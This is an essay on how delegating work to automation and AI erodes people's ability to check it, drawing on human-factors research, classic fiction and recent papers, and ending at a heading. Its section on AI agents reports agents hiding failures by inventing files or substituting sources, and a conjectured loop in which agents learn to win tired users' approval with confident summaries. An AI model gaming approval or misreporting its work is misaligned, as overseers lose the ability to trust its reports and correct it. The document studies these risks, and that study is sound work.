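# Trusting AI with More and More Work, and Losing the Ability to Check It

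## What it means to hand work to a machine and still check it

Automation seldom moves work completely from people to machines. An autopilot flies most of a long flight while the pilots remain responsible for it, and a program drafts a contract that a lawyer then signs. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked for more than forty years how well people can supervise machines that do their former tasks. Much of the debate goes back to a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*. The question now also arises in offices, clinics and everyday advice, because AI delivers finished work such as a diagnosis, a report or a computer program. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), describes a shift from supervising automated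 processes to evaluating work that AI has produced.

### A scan, a program and a doctor

A hospital might use software to look for bleeding inside the skull. The software marks suspect regions on a CT scan, a set of cross-sectional X-ray images of the patient's head, and gives a probability that there is bleeding. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at the images and the marks, decides what is there and signs the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to explain how people can supervise AI. Most of the subject's vocabulary can be illustrated with this ordinary example.

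Delegation means letting a machine do a task while a person or institution remains responsible for the result. The hospital has delegated the search for bleeding to software. Delegation comes in degrees, and the hospital could go further by letting the software clear scans alone and send only the marked ones to a doctor. It would still be responsible for every missed bleed, but no person would look at the scans the software had cleared.

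Checking, or verification, means finding out by one's own effort whether the machine's output is right. The radiologist checks when she reads the images and forms a view. Reading the software's probability score does not count, and neither does reading an explanation it generates. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) points out that such an explanation is one more output somebody has to evaluate. The radiologist can test a mark the software made by looking at one spot, but to learn whether it missed something, she has to read the whole scan, which is the work the hospital bought the software to save.

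The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that a human checker finds. It is easy to confuse with accuracy. Say the software gets 10 scans in 1,000 wrong and the radiologist finds two of those errors. Her catch rate is 20%, yet 992 of the 1,000 final reports are correct, provided she adds no mistakes. A hospital that tracks only the accuracy of its reports would not notice that she misses most of the software's errors. To measure the catch rate, it has to know where the errors are, either because it planted them or because it has an independent record of the correct findings. The catch rate also doesn't count cases where the doctor overrules software that was right.

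Human oversight is broader than one doctor's check. It is the arrangement by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them time. In their example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual decline in the software's performance), and a clinical lead can suspend the software. One person may hold two roles, as when the radiologist who corrects a report also warns the safety officer that the same error keeps recurring. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough power to act on it, because responsibility without power creates an illusion of control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

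Suppose the software works well for a year, and the radiologist starts to pass unmarked scans after a few seconds. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than the task requires because it has usually been right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, reports that most definitions share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard demands, and performance fails as a result. The standard is hard to set. Checking less is not a fault in itself, since a very reliable machine may need less checking, and people who disagree about how much it needs will disagree about who is complacent. The third condition is also a problem, because a careless radiologist whose software happened to make no mistakes that month would not count as complacent. It is simpler to apply the word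 to insufficient monitoring, whether or not an error got through.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or missing what it failed to flag, despite evidence that it is wrong. It concerns the person's decisions more than their monitoring. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, the software marks nothing and the radiologist overlooks a bleed that is visible on the image. In a commission error, the software marks a harmless calcium deposit and she reports a bleed, although she would have recognised the deposit if she had read the scan without the software. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman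 and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after watching a machine do the work. The scan is a mild case, because the image stays still and the radiologist can start again from the beginning. The problem is harder in flying, because a pilot who has lost none of her skill may still not know what the aircraft has been doing for the past ten minutes, and she has to work that out before she can act. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the same problem in medicine, where people lose track of what the automation is and is not handling and are unprepared when control returns to them.

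### Three ways to lose a check

If an audit finds a low catch rate among the hospital's radiologists, the cause is unclear from the rate alone, because a check can fail for three different reasons.

A radiologist may still be able to check the machine's work but stop doing so. This is a loss of attention, usually in the form of complacency. Automation bias mostly belongs here too, since a doctor who defers to a wrong mark from the software would often have judged correctly without it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen with software that rates cancer risk. The program is given an image unlike those it was trained on but still reports a low risk with high confidence, and a busy clinician who has found it dependable does not consider alternatives.

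She may instead look carefully but have lost the skill to see the error, in which case more time with the image would not help. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the old objection to unskilled supervisors, that they would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

Finally there may be too much output for anyone to check, or output too hard for anyone to judge. The volume problem is close to arithmetic, and *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper on AI and the demand for labour, writes it down. Let *G* be the number of outputs, *κ* the human capacity that each one takes to check, and *V* the capacity available. Let *m* be the share of checking that a mechanical test can do without people. When capacity falls short of the load,

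checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*).

In the paper's illustration, *m* is 0.2 and people can do half of the checking left to them, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles but the staff stays the same, the share falls to 0.4, and with further growth it falls towards 0.2. This happens even if the checkers are diligent and skilled and the machine is not getting worse. The paper says this is a limit on capacity, separate from the error rate of unchecked outputs and from how people spread their attention.

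Difficulty enters the formula through *κ*. Harder outputs take more expert time to check, and for some outputs expert time does not help. A radiologist can look at a scan and say whether there is bleeding, but if software predicts that a patient will have a stroke within ten years, she can only wait. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which rises when feedback is slow or expertise is scarce. The paper predicts that the cost of producing output will fall faster than the cost of verifying it. For some tasks, verification would then cost more than it was worth even where it was technically possible, and firms would deploy the output unverified.

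The three losses make one another worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers many AI agents working across organisations, calls the combined condition oversight saturation. Agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time the reviewers may lose the knowledge that reviewing takes. All of this can happen well before anything visibly fails. It is still useful to distinguish the losses, because a hospital that addresses the wrong one wastes its money.

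| What is missing | What would show it | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The radiologist misses planted errors in routine work, but finds them when someone warns her that a scan contains one | Fewer competing tasks; a first reading before the marks appear | A course in reading scans |
| Skill | She misses the error even with a warning and plenty of time, while a colleague who works without the software finds it | Regular practice without the software | Reminders to be careful |
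| Capacity (volume) | The checks would take more hours than the staff has | Fewer outputs, more staff, mechanical tests, checking a sample | Asking the same people for more vigilance |
| Any means of judging (difficulty) | Independent experts cannot say whether the output is right | Tracking outcomes; limiting what the software may decide | More practice of the old task |

The warning in the first two rows restores attention but leaves skill unchanged, so a doctor who improves sharply after a warning probably had an attention problem. The test is imperfect because a warned reader searches harder than any doctor does throughout a working day. The problems also overlap in real cases. Skilled readers are usually faster, so lost skill raises *κ* and shows up as a shortage of hours.

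### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, however, quotes a definition under which clinicians have fewer opportunities to exercise particular skills, whether or not they lose those skills. By that definition, a department deskills its doctors on the day it installs the software, before anyone's performance has changed. A claim that deskilling is widespread can therefore mean that many clinicians have lost skills, or only that they have fewer chances to use them.

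Sometimes a person never acquires a skill in the first place because a machine did the practice work. Medical writers often call this never-skilling, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls it upskilling inhibition. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a trainee who always sees the software's differential, the list of diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms, before writing her own. The article likens this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Experts who trained before the software arrived, such as the colonoscopy doctors whom Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied, can lose skills they once had. Her problem will not show up as a decline, because a trainee who has never worked without the software has little skill to lose.

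Testing doctors once without the machine cannot distinguish those who have lost a skill from those who never learned it, since both may fail. Greengrass suggests looking at how fast they improve with practice. People tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, even when they can recall none of it, so a deskilled doctor should improve quickly, unlike one who never learned. This is a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed for doctors who work with AI. He adds that experienced doctors can also fail to learn. A senior doctor who meets a rare condition for the first time is a novice with that condition, and unfamiliar cases may be the ones on which she most wants the software's help.

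Greengrass also discusses mis-skilling, in which a person picks up the machine's mistakes. If the software routinely dismisses small bleeds close to the bone and the radiologist learns to do the same, she still checks its work, but her agreement is no longer evidence that it is right.

Skill can also disappear from a group without any one person losing it. A radiologist who forgets how to read scans without AI can ask a colleague, and a hospital can send its difficult scans elsewhere. But if every hospital adopts similar software and trainees stop learning to read without it, the profession loses the skill as older doctors retire. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* raises the possibility of a whole generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI, and *Deskilling dilemma* predicts that the problem will appear across the profession and society. Tests of individual doctors over a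 few months would miss it. Researchers would have to compare doctors who trained in different years and count how many can still do the work and teach it. A refresher course can restore one doctor's skill, but a profession has to keep training posts open to preserve it. The profession may need only some of its members to have the skill, if the others can reach them in time.

### Where the disagreement lies

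Four views recur in the literature. One is that reliance destroys oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who keep using AI agents come to trust them too much and lose their own skills, which erodes their ability to oversee the agents. Others think it reasonable to let an old skill go once a machine does the task better, much as people gave up long division for calculators, and to put the effort into new skills. The title of *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* expresses that hope for physicians. A third view is that practice, design and law can preserve oversight. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work Tong (2026) reviews in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats automation and human control as separate scales and argues that a good design can be high on both. The last view is that machines can check other machines, which would raise *m* in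 the formula above and leave less for people to do. Some of these views are compatible. Someone can accept that skills fade but deny that it matters, or worry about volume but care little about skill.

Five questions divide them:

1. Do people stop checking machines that are usually right? If attention holds up, much of the alarm is misplaced.
2. Do skills fade when a machine does the work, and do newcomers fail to learn them? The pessimists need this to happen faster than ordinary practice can repair it.
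3. When is a check worth its cost? Complacency and sensible economy can look identical from outside, and only the price of an uncaught error separates them.
4. Could people manage without the machines if they had to? Giving up a skill is a smaller risk where the machine rarely fails, or where others can still do the work.
5. Can practice, design, law or other machines keep a check in place? Other machines could relieve the shortage of hours, but someone would still have to find out whether the checking machine is right.

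## Stories in which people forget how their machines work

Well before Bainbridge's 1983 paper, fiction writers described people who could no longer check their machines. Their stories still shape the argument over AI. A story can also follow people's dependence on a machine from the first convenience to the final outcome, which few studies can do. The best-known examples cover food and shelter, medicine, jobs, advice and arithmetic. In most of them the machine works very well, so it is hard to notice that people have lost the ability to check it.

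### A Machine that nobody understands

The English novelist E. M. Forster published *The Machine Stops* in a university review in 1909. In its imagined future, people live underground, one to a room, and a worldwide system called the Machine supplies everything they need. Buttons bring food, clothing, music, a hot bath or a bed. When the main character, Vashti, feels unwell, her son telegraphs a doctor and medical apparatus drops from the ceiling of her room to treat her. A book in each room lists which button to press in every situation. A Central Committee is nominally in charge, but Forster writes that it announces changes without causing them.

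People lose their physical ability early. The authorities kill infants who look likely to grow strong, because strength would make them unhappy in such a life. On the gangway to an air-ship, a passenger drops his book, and the floor does not lift it back to him as it would in his room. He feels the muscles of his arm to see how they failed him and leaves the book where it lies.

Knowledge of the Machine disappears less obviously. Its builders left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Every part still has a competent attendant, and none of them has been careless, but nobody can judge whether the whole is working properly.

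People also give up the means of checking for themselves. Vashti's son Kuno exercises until he is strong enough to climb out through an old ventilation shaft, and on the surface, which everyone believes to be nearly lifeless, he sees ferns and a living woman. Vashti asks whether any air-ship has detected such life or any lecturer has dealt with it. When he says no, she considers the matter settled. But air-ship passengers keep the blinds down, and lecturers soon compile their lectures on the sea from other lectures. When the authorities abolish respirators, the masks people need outside, hardly anyone objects, even though no one can then test a claim about the surface by going there.

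The first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil a symphony, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the machine that writes poetry produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair but refuses to tell her whether others have complained, so she cannot learn from it that the decline is general. In time she hears the sighs as part of the melody, and her standard for the Machine has fallen along with its performance. When Kuno warns her that the Machine is stopping, she and a friend agree that the phrase means nothing to them. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as partly about a shrinking capacity to picture a different reality. The friends' reply fits that reading, and people who cannot imagine a breakdown have no reason to look for signs of one.

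In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," beds fail to appear all over the world, and people cannot get used to going without sleep. The Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People had left repairs to the Machine too, so nobody else can make them. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. Communications stop, then light and air, and Vashti's city dies. People notice the knowledge they have lost only when they need it. Some people survive on the surface, including exiles whom the Machine had expelled to die.

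### Tools cleverer than their users

In Kornbluth's *The Little Black Bag* (1950), the tools keep working. Dr Hemingway, a general practitioner some five centuries from now, can barely finish a sentence. He still removes appendixes, delivers babies and correctly diagnoses hundreds of illnesses, because his bag holds instruments that almost run themselves. A plastic card lists the systems of the body down one side and kinds of trouble or treatment across the top. The square where row and column meet gives the syringe, setting and dose.

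Kornbluth explains Hemingway's dimness by heredity, with less intelligent people having had more children for twenty generations. The biology is poor, and under this explanation nobody in the story loses a skill through disuse. His more useful idea is that technology has a "masking effect". A badly educated clerk with an adding machine seems a better calculator than a medieval mathematician who counted on his fingers. A patient who judged Hemingway by his results would think him an excellent doctor, and only a test of his unassisted performance would show otherwise. The story's original introduction, which Amazing Stories reprints in *The Many Lives of The Little Black Bag*, presented this as the normal progress of technology, in which gadgets become simpler, the laws behind them become more complex, and users need less and less skill of their own.

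A few brilliant people do understand the tools. They pose as bottle-washers and clinic assistants, hand out the bags and quietly run the world. One of them, out of boredom, gives a dim physicist the plan for a time machine, which sends Hemingway's bag to the twentieth century. There it ends up with Dr Full, an alcoholic expelled from his medical society. Called to a feverish child, Full follows the card to a syringe whose contents he cannot identify. He injects himself first to see whether it does any harm, then the child, who recovers at once.

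Later a journalist who exposes quacks visits Full's clinic, and Full tells her that he has removed an old tuberculosis scar from her lung. Her chest specialist compares X-rays from before and after the visit and finds healthy tissue where the scar was. He does not accept that Full caused the change, but she works out for herself that he did, without knowing how the instruments work. People can sometimes check a result even if nobody understands the method. Her editor decides that nobody would believe her article and drops it.

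The story also contains a working system of human oversight. In Hemingway's time a keeper named Al watches a board with a light for each bag. He leaves lost bags switched on, since they can hardly do harm and may do some good, and a light shows only when someone kills with one. When Full decides to give the bag to the College of Surgeons, his assistant Angie, who wants the income, fights him for it and stabs him with one of its knives. The light comes on and Al switches the bag off. At that moment Angie is showing a nervous customer that a knife from the bag can cut skin and slip harmlessly past blood vessels. She has just passed it through her forearm without leaving a wound, and now she draws it across her own throat and dies. She trusted the knife because it had never failed, but she could not tell from its record that a man five centuries away could switch it off. Al did what an overseer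 should do on the information he had, but he could not see who was using the bag or for what.

In Isaac Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (1958), Earth is fighting a long war using computers designed by other computers, and people can no longer multiply. A lowly technician named Myron Aub has worked out how to do sums on paper by studying very old, human-designed computers. He multiplies 17 by 23 in front of a general and a congressman. The congressman confirms the answer on his pocket computer, whereas people once used arithmetic to check machines. Until Aub's discovery, nobody could have noticed if the machines were wrong.

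In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", a whole society has never learned to do arithmetic by hand. Its computers don't break down, so people discover what they were missing only when Aub, a technician, works out the method again. Asimov shows the recovery doing harm. Computers are expensive, so a general plans missiles with men aboard to do the calculating, and Aub kills himself.

### Jobs by recording and by headset

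Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is named after a piano that plays a recorded performance with no one at the keys. In the novel, engineers have recorded the movements of a master machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape, and the tape now runs lathes without him. Hertz was proud to be chosen. The tape preserves his movements but not the judgement he would have used to adapt to a new part or a worn tool. Most of his fellow workers end up in the army or in a public works corps with little to do.

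In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, the factories run well, so no breakdown reveals what the workers have lost. People rebel because the factories no longer need them. After smashing the machines, some of them happily repair a broken soft-drink dispenser. They still have the skill, at least for one generation, but they no longer hold any position from which they could correct or stop the factories.

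In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a burger chain whose stores vary in quality commissions software to replace its managers. The software uses data from the cash registers and the time clock to predict when the bins will be full and the toilets dirty. It gives each employee instructions through a headset, one step at a time. Staff still mop the floor, but the software decides when it needs mopping. They are happy to take its orders, which they find "a major relief". Customers can press buttons to report a problem, but the reports go to the same software.

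Rival chains then install similar systems, and by about 2014 in the story nearly every American business with many low-paid workers has one. Brain says they had to do this to compete. The systems later begin exchanging information, so a worker rated badly by one employer's software may be unable to get work with other employers. By then the firms have cut their middle managers, who knew how a store ran and could have questioned an instruction.

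Some of this technology is now real. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain is testing headsets that recite recipes, warn managers about low stock and track how friendly staff are to customers. The alerts still go to human managers, which is a large difference from *Manna*. A cook who hears the recipe every time has less reason to learn it, but a product test is not evidence that cooks have forgotten anything. Similar hardware also appears in Reinbold's fictional *General American*, in which a manager unboxes an AI headset with built-in glasses for an anxious and excited crew on the morning that the whole chain adopts it.

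Graham's *Work in the Future* (2026) describes *The Chef* (2021), a short film in which an old cook reluctantly trains a humanoid robot called William. When William asks for exact measurements, the cook answers that Chinese cooking is a feeling. He comes to prefer the robot to his young human assistant because it is more attentive, and he seems to think of it as his successor. Protesters, including the assistant, then destroy it. Graham asks elsewhere how people will gain the experience to make complex decisions if machines take the entry-level work, and the film illustrates the problem. The cook gives his attention to the robot, so the assistant learns less, and once the robot is destroyed no one is left to carry on the cook's skill.

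### Advice that is never wrong

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted his fable *The Whispering Earring* to his blog in 2012 under the heading *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring first advises anyone who puts it on to take it off. If the wearer refuses, it never repeats the suggestion and moves on to other decisions, and its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. It begins with major choices, such as whether to become a soldier, and goes on to bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it dictates single muscle movements in a language of hisses and clicks, which the wearer obeys by reflex. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following the advice, and most ended up rich and well loved. But the priests who prepare the dead for burial have noticed that the wearers' neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, has wasted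 away.

The people in Forster's story realize they no longer understand their machine when it stops delivering beds. Someone wearing the earring would never notice what she had lost, because nothing in her life goes wrong. Only an outsider, the sage Kadmi Rachumion, asks the priests about it. He then wears the earring for two hours, questions it, takes it off and advises the city to lock it away.

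Alexander's readers disagreed at once. One did not see why it mattered who was living such a successful life. Alexander asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain and then lived about the same life, only better. Another reader said he would wear the earring a day or two a week and take it off for a month whenever he could see no plausible reason for an instruction. This rule would make him check the earring's advice and keep him in practice. But he would miss any good advice that he was too slow to understand, and the rule would fail at the last stage, since "contract your biceps" has no visible reason on its own. A third reader found the shrunken brain too obvious a warning. He imagined glasses with a dial that made bad ideas sound irritating and healthy food taste wonderful. The wearer would choose every setting and never feel that anything had been taken away.

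*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 essay, rejects the horror altogether. It argues that if people with a withered neocortex still love their families and pursue their own goals, the earring must be holding what the brain used to hold. The earring would then be an artificial part of the mind, much like a wheelchair that lets a partly paralysed man move about even as his legs weaken further. One critic replied that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would, so it does not reproduce the wearer's own. Another observed that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess.

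Both sides accept Alexander's premise that the earring is always right. Under that premise, not checking the earring causes no mistakes, so the only question left is whether thinking for oneself has value in itself. Real advisers are not guaranteed to be right, and if one became unreliable, a person who had lost the ability to reason would be the least able to notice.

### Small steps and the way back

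Nobody in these stories chooses the final state. The wearer takes advice about breakfast because the advice about a career was good. Forster's citizens give up their respirators when few of them still go outside, so they lose little at the time. *Manna* adds competition. A chain that refused the software would lose business to those that bought it, so buying it makes sense for each chain, whatever the result for everyone.

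Fewer of these stories involve people learning to tolerate faults than their reputation suggests. Such faults matter only in Forster's, where the Machine decays slowly and its users have plenty of warning. Kornbluth's instruments fail without warning because someone turned them off, and the software in *Manna* does what its owners bought it to do. Training a society to notice small defects might have saved Forster's Vashti, but it would not have helped Kornbluth's Angie.

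People in these stories have some hope of recovering as long as a source of the lost knowledge or ability survives outside the system. Aub has ancient computers that humans designed, and Kuno has a railway platform where he can walk until his legs are strong. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Into the Comet* (1960), the crew of a spaceship whose computer has failed work out their course home on abacuses, because one man aboard remembers how to use one. One person who remembers may be enough for a story to end well, though a story can end badly even when the forgetting is incomplete.

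### What scholars make of the pattern, and what fiction can prove

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. One hope is "ease", a life free from work, and its matching fear is "obsolescence", becoming redundant. Control links the two, because people welcome ease only as long as they feel in charge of the machines that provide it. The burger staff in *Manna* first feel relief, which fits the hope, and later become helpless, which fits the fear.

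The pair fits stories about jobs better than stories about checking, because being unneeded is different from being unable to do the work. Vonnegut's machinists can do the work, but nobody wants them to. Kornbluth's Dr. Hemingway has a full day at the clinic, but he could do almost nothing without his automated medical bag. A society could avoid obsolescence by keeping a person in every job and still have no one able to catch a machine's mistake.

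Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), doubts that the genre is a good place to think about AI. Walton argues that recent short stories are mostly about whether machines can feel, love or rebel, and say little about systems that learn from data. Walton also lists harms that a human-like character can't represent well, including deskilling and the knowledge that institutions lose when they outsource work to AI. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up a robot's mind because it is opaque, but the robot narrates the book and explains herself very well, so she is not hard to interpret in the way real models are.

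The criticism applies well to *TempBot*, a 2006 film that Graham also describes, in which an office robot becomes infatuated with a manager. It applies less to Forster, Kornbluth and Brain, who give their machines little or no inner life and write about what happens to the people. That may explain why commentators on the AI of the 2020s have returned to stories written long before it. In an essay on his TeachPrivacy blog, the law professor Daniel Solove sees today's AI summaries foreshadowed in the way Forster's lecturer praises second-hand ideas. He concludes that society is well on its way to Forster's dystopia.

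Forster foresaw screens in "The Machine Stops," but that is weak evidence that the collapse he imagined will happen. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly. Readers rediscovered it once some of its details had come true, and they quote the video calls more often than the enforced physical weakness or the prayers to the Machine.

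The number of writers who have told a similar story adds little evidence, because writers read one another. Black Gate's *Silas P. Cornu's Dry Calculator*, which takes Asimov's forgotten arithmetic as its example, questions whether any writer in the genre ever had a truly original idea. Plots also need trouble. A town that kept a few people in practice and came through a power cut unharmed would make a dull story, so such towns may be rarer in fiction than in the world. Some stories have friendly machines, such as Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), where they manage the world economy for human benefit, but that story is no better evidence for its ending than Forster's is for its own.

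A story can show that each event in a sequence could plausibly lead to the next. Forster makes it believable that a system could have an expert for every part and none for the whole, and that people who cannot compare complaints would each get used to a general decline. Anyone who says this could never happen has to identify the step that would fail. The story is not evidence of how often this happens, how long it takes or whether ordinary practice would prevent it, because the author decides those things, and another author could decide differently about the same machine.

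## The argument that relying on machines destroys the ability to supervise them

Forster could decide that nobody in his story understood the Machine, but researchers who expect something similar of real machines have to argue for each step. Their argument starts with one operator in a control room and ends with whole societies, and there is less evidence for the later steps. In the table, "observed" means somebody has measured or recorded the thing itself, "inferred" means it follows by reasoning from observations of something else, and "conjectured" means nobody has yet shown it happening.

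| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Skills fade when people stop using them, and nobody can watch an uneventful display attentively for long | Observed |
| Automation therefore leaves supervisors least ready for the emergencies they are there to handle | Inferred |
| Later supervisors, who never did the work by hand, will be less able than the first ones | Inferred |
| People who supervise AI agents tire and approve actions without examining them | Observed, mostly through users' own reports and early studies |
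| Training on those approvals makes AI better at getting approval than at deserving it | Conjectured |
| Governments and firms serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation | Inferred from history |
| Once AI replaces people, institutions will stop serving them, and people will be unable to reverse this | Conjectured |

### The operator who keeps the hard part

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where a few operators keep a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows at their proper values. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with a computer, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may give little thought to helping anyone do them. The operators' main duties are then to check that the computer is working and to take over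 if it is not.

An operator who only watches a machine doesn't practice the skills needed to take over from it. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a veteran who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged an adjustment. He has probably taken over because something went wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

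Operators who stop running a process by hand also lose knowledge of it, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argues that operators come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course cannot replace practice. The out-of-the-loop problem makes a sudden takeover even harder. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who answers an alarm must act without that preparation.

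Research on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Later experiments have tested how far these limits apply when people monitor machines that are usually right.

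Even an alert and skilled operator would have trouble supervising a computer that was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. He cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, so he can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, his doubts are weak evidence that it is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that he has "an impossible task". More practice would not help, because he has no means of judging the decisions.

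The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. In 1983 many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, early results are misleading, and a good safety record could reassure managers just as the people behind it retire. Bainbridge gives no data on later operators, so this is a prediction from how people learn. The prediction is hard to refute early, because good results are expected at first even if it is correct.

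She did not conclude that automation must ruin supervision. She suggested regular practice and reported studies in which automation helped. Manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot improved performance in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, but less when the trouble was in the conditions outside. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, and a manager who sees no failures will find that investment hard to defend.

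### Supervising by approving requests

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A plant operator watches variables whose correct values can be stated, whereas an agent's supervisor receives long documents or programs that often have no single right answer. She also gets a record of the agent's plans, reasoning and use of other software, which grows faster than she can read it. She cannot wait until the work is finished to check it, because by then the agent may have deleted files or made private data public. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions, since people use agents to avoid specifying each step. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

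The person supervising an AI agent is usually its user, who also wants the job finished. When the agent keeps asking for permission, users start approving by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced software developers also take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These habits are practical, but an agent's account of its work can be misleading, and a test finds only the errors its author thought of.

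The paper's slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving an agent's work gives no practice in doing it, so experts risk losing their skills and newcomers risk never learning them. Approval fatigue has been observed among users of coding agents, who report that their attention drifts, and researchers have watched developers take shortcuts. A lasting loss of ability among the supervisors of agents is still an inference, and much of the evidence for it comes from older automation or other uses of AI. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence does not show whether they would miss an agent's mistake a year later.

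Their most original claim is that an AI system, unlike Bainbridge's computer, can change when its operator gets tired, because developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how users respond to them. Suppose an agent can present the same risky plan in two ways. In one, it lists the files it will delete and says that nobody has checked for backups. In the other, it gives a short, confident summary. An alert user would question both, but a tired user questions the first because she sees the warning, and approves the second. If the developers count her approval as a success, training favours the confident summary. Later plans become easier to skim, users find less in them to question, and their approval becomes even weaker evidence that the work is right.

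In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In this loop, the measure depends on a tired person's judgment, which the system exploits even if nobody intends it to. An agent could also learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources.

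They call the loop "potential" and present no case in which all of it has happened. Evidence supports some parts of it. Users prefer and trust models that agree with them, even where those models are less useful as a check on their judgement. But nobody has shown that fatigue in ordinary use changes enough approvals to alter what a model learns. They also note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI systems, which would reduce the influence of tired users on training but also make it harder for people to correct the models through their feedback.

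The authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust a search engine. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they come. They add that agents are improving faster than research on human cognition can follow. Both points suggest that adapting will be harder this time, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

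### Switching the system off

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation may not regain its old ability by withdrawing its AI system. He calls the lasting loss of expertise and judgement "capability debris". Managers may find that they have too few skilled staff, that nobody remembers the unwritten know-how, and that the remaining staff no longer trust their own decisions.

The idea is plausible, but Frimpong's cases do not establish it. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". No independent account describes how its recruiters judged candidates afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on them is an inference. His other case, which is much better documented, is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry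 found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Debt, distrust and disputes over compensation lasted long after the authority stopped using the algorithm, but these serious harms don't show that the officials had lost a skill.

### Institutions that no longer need people

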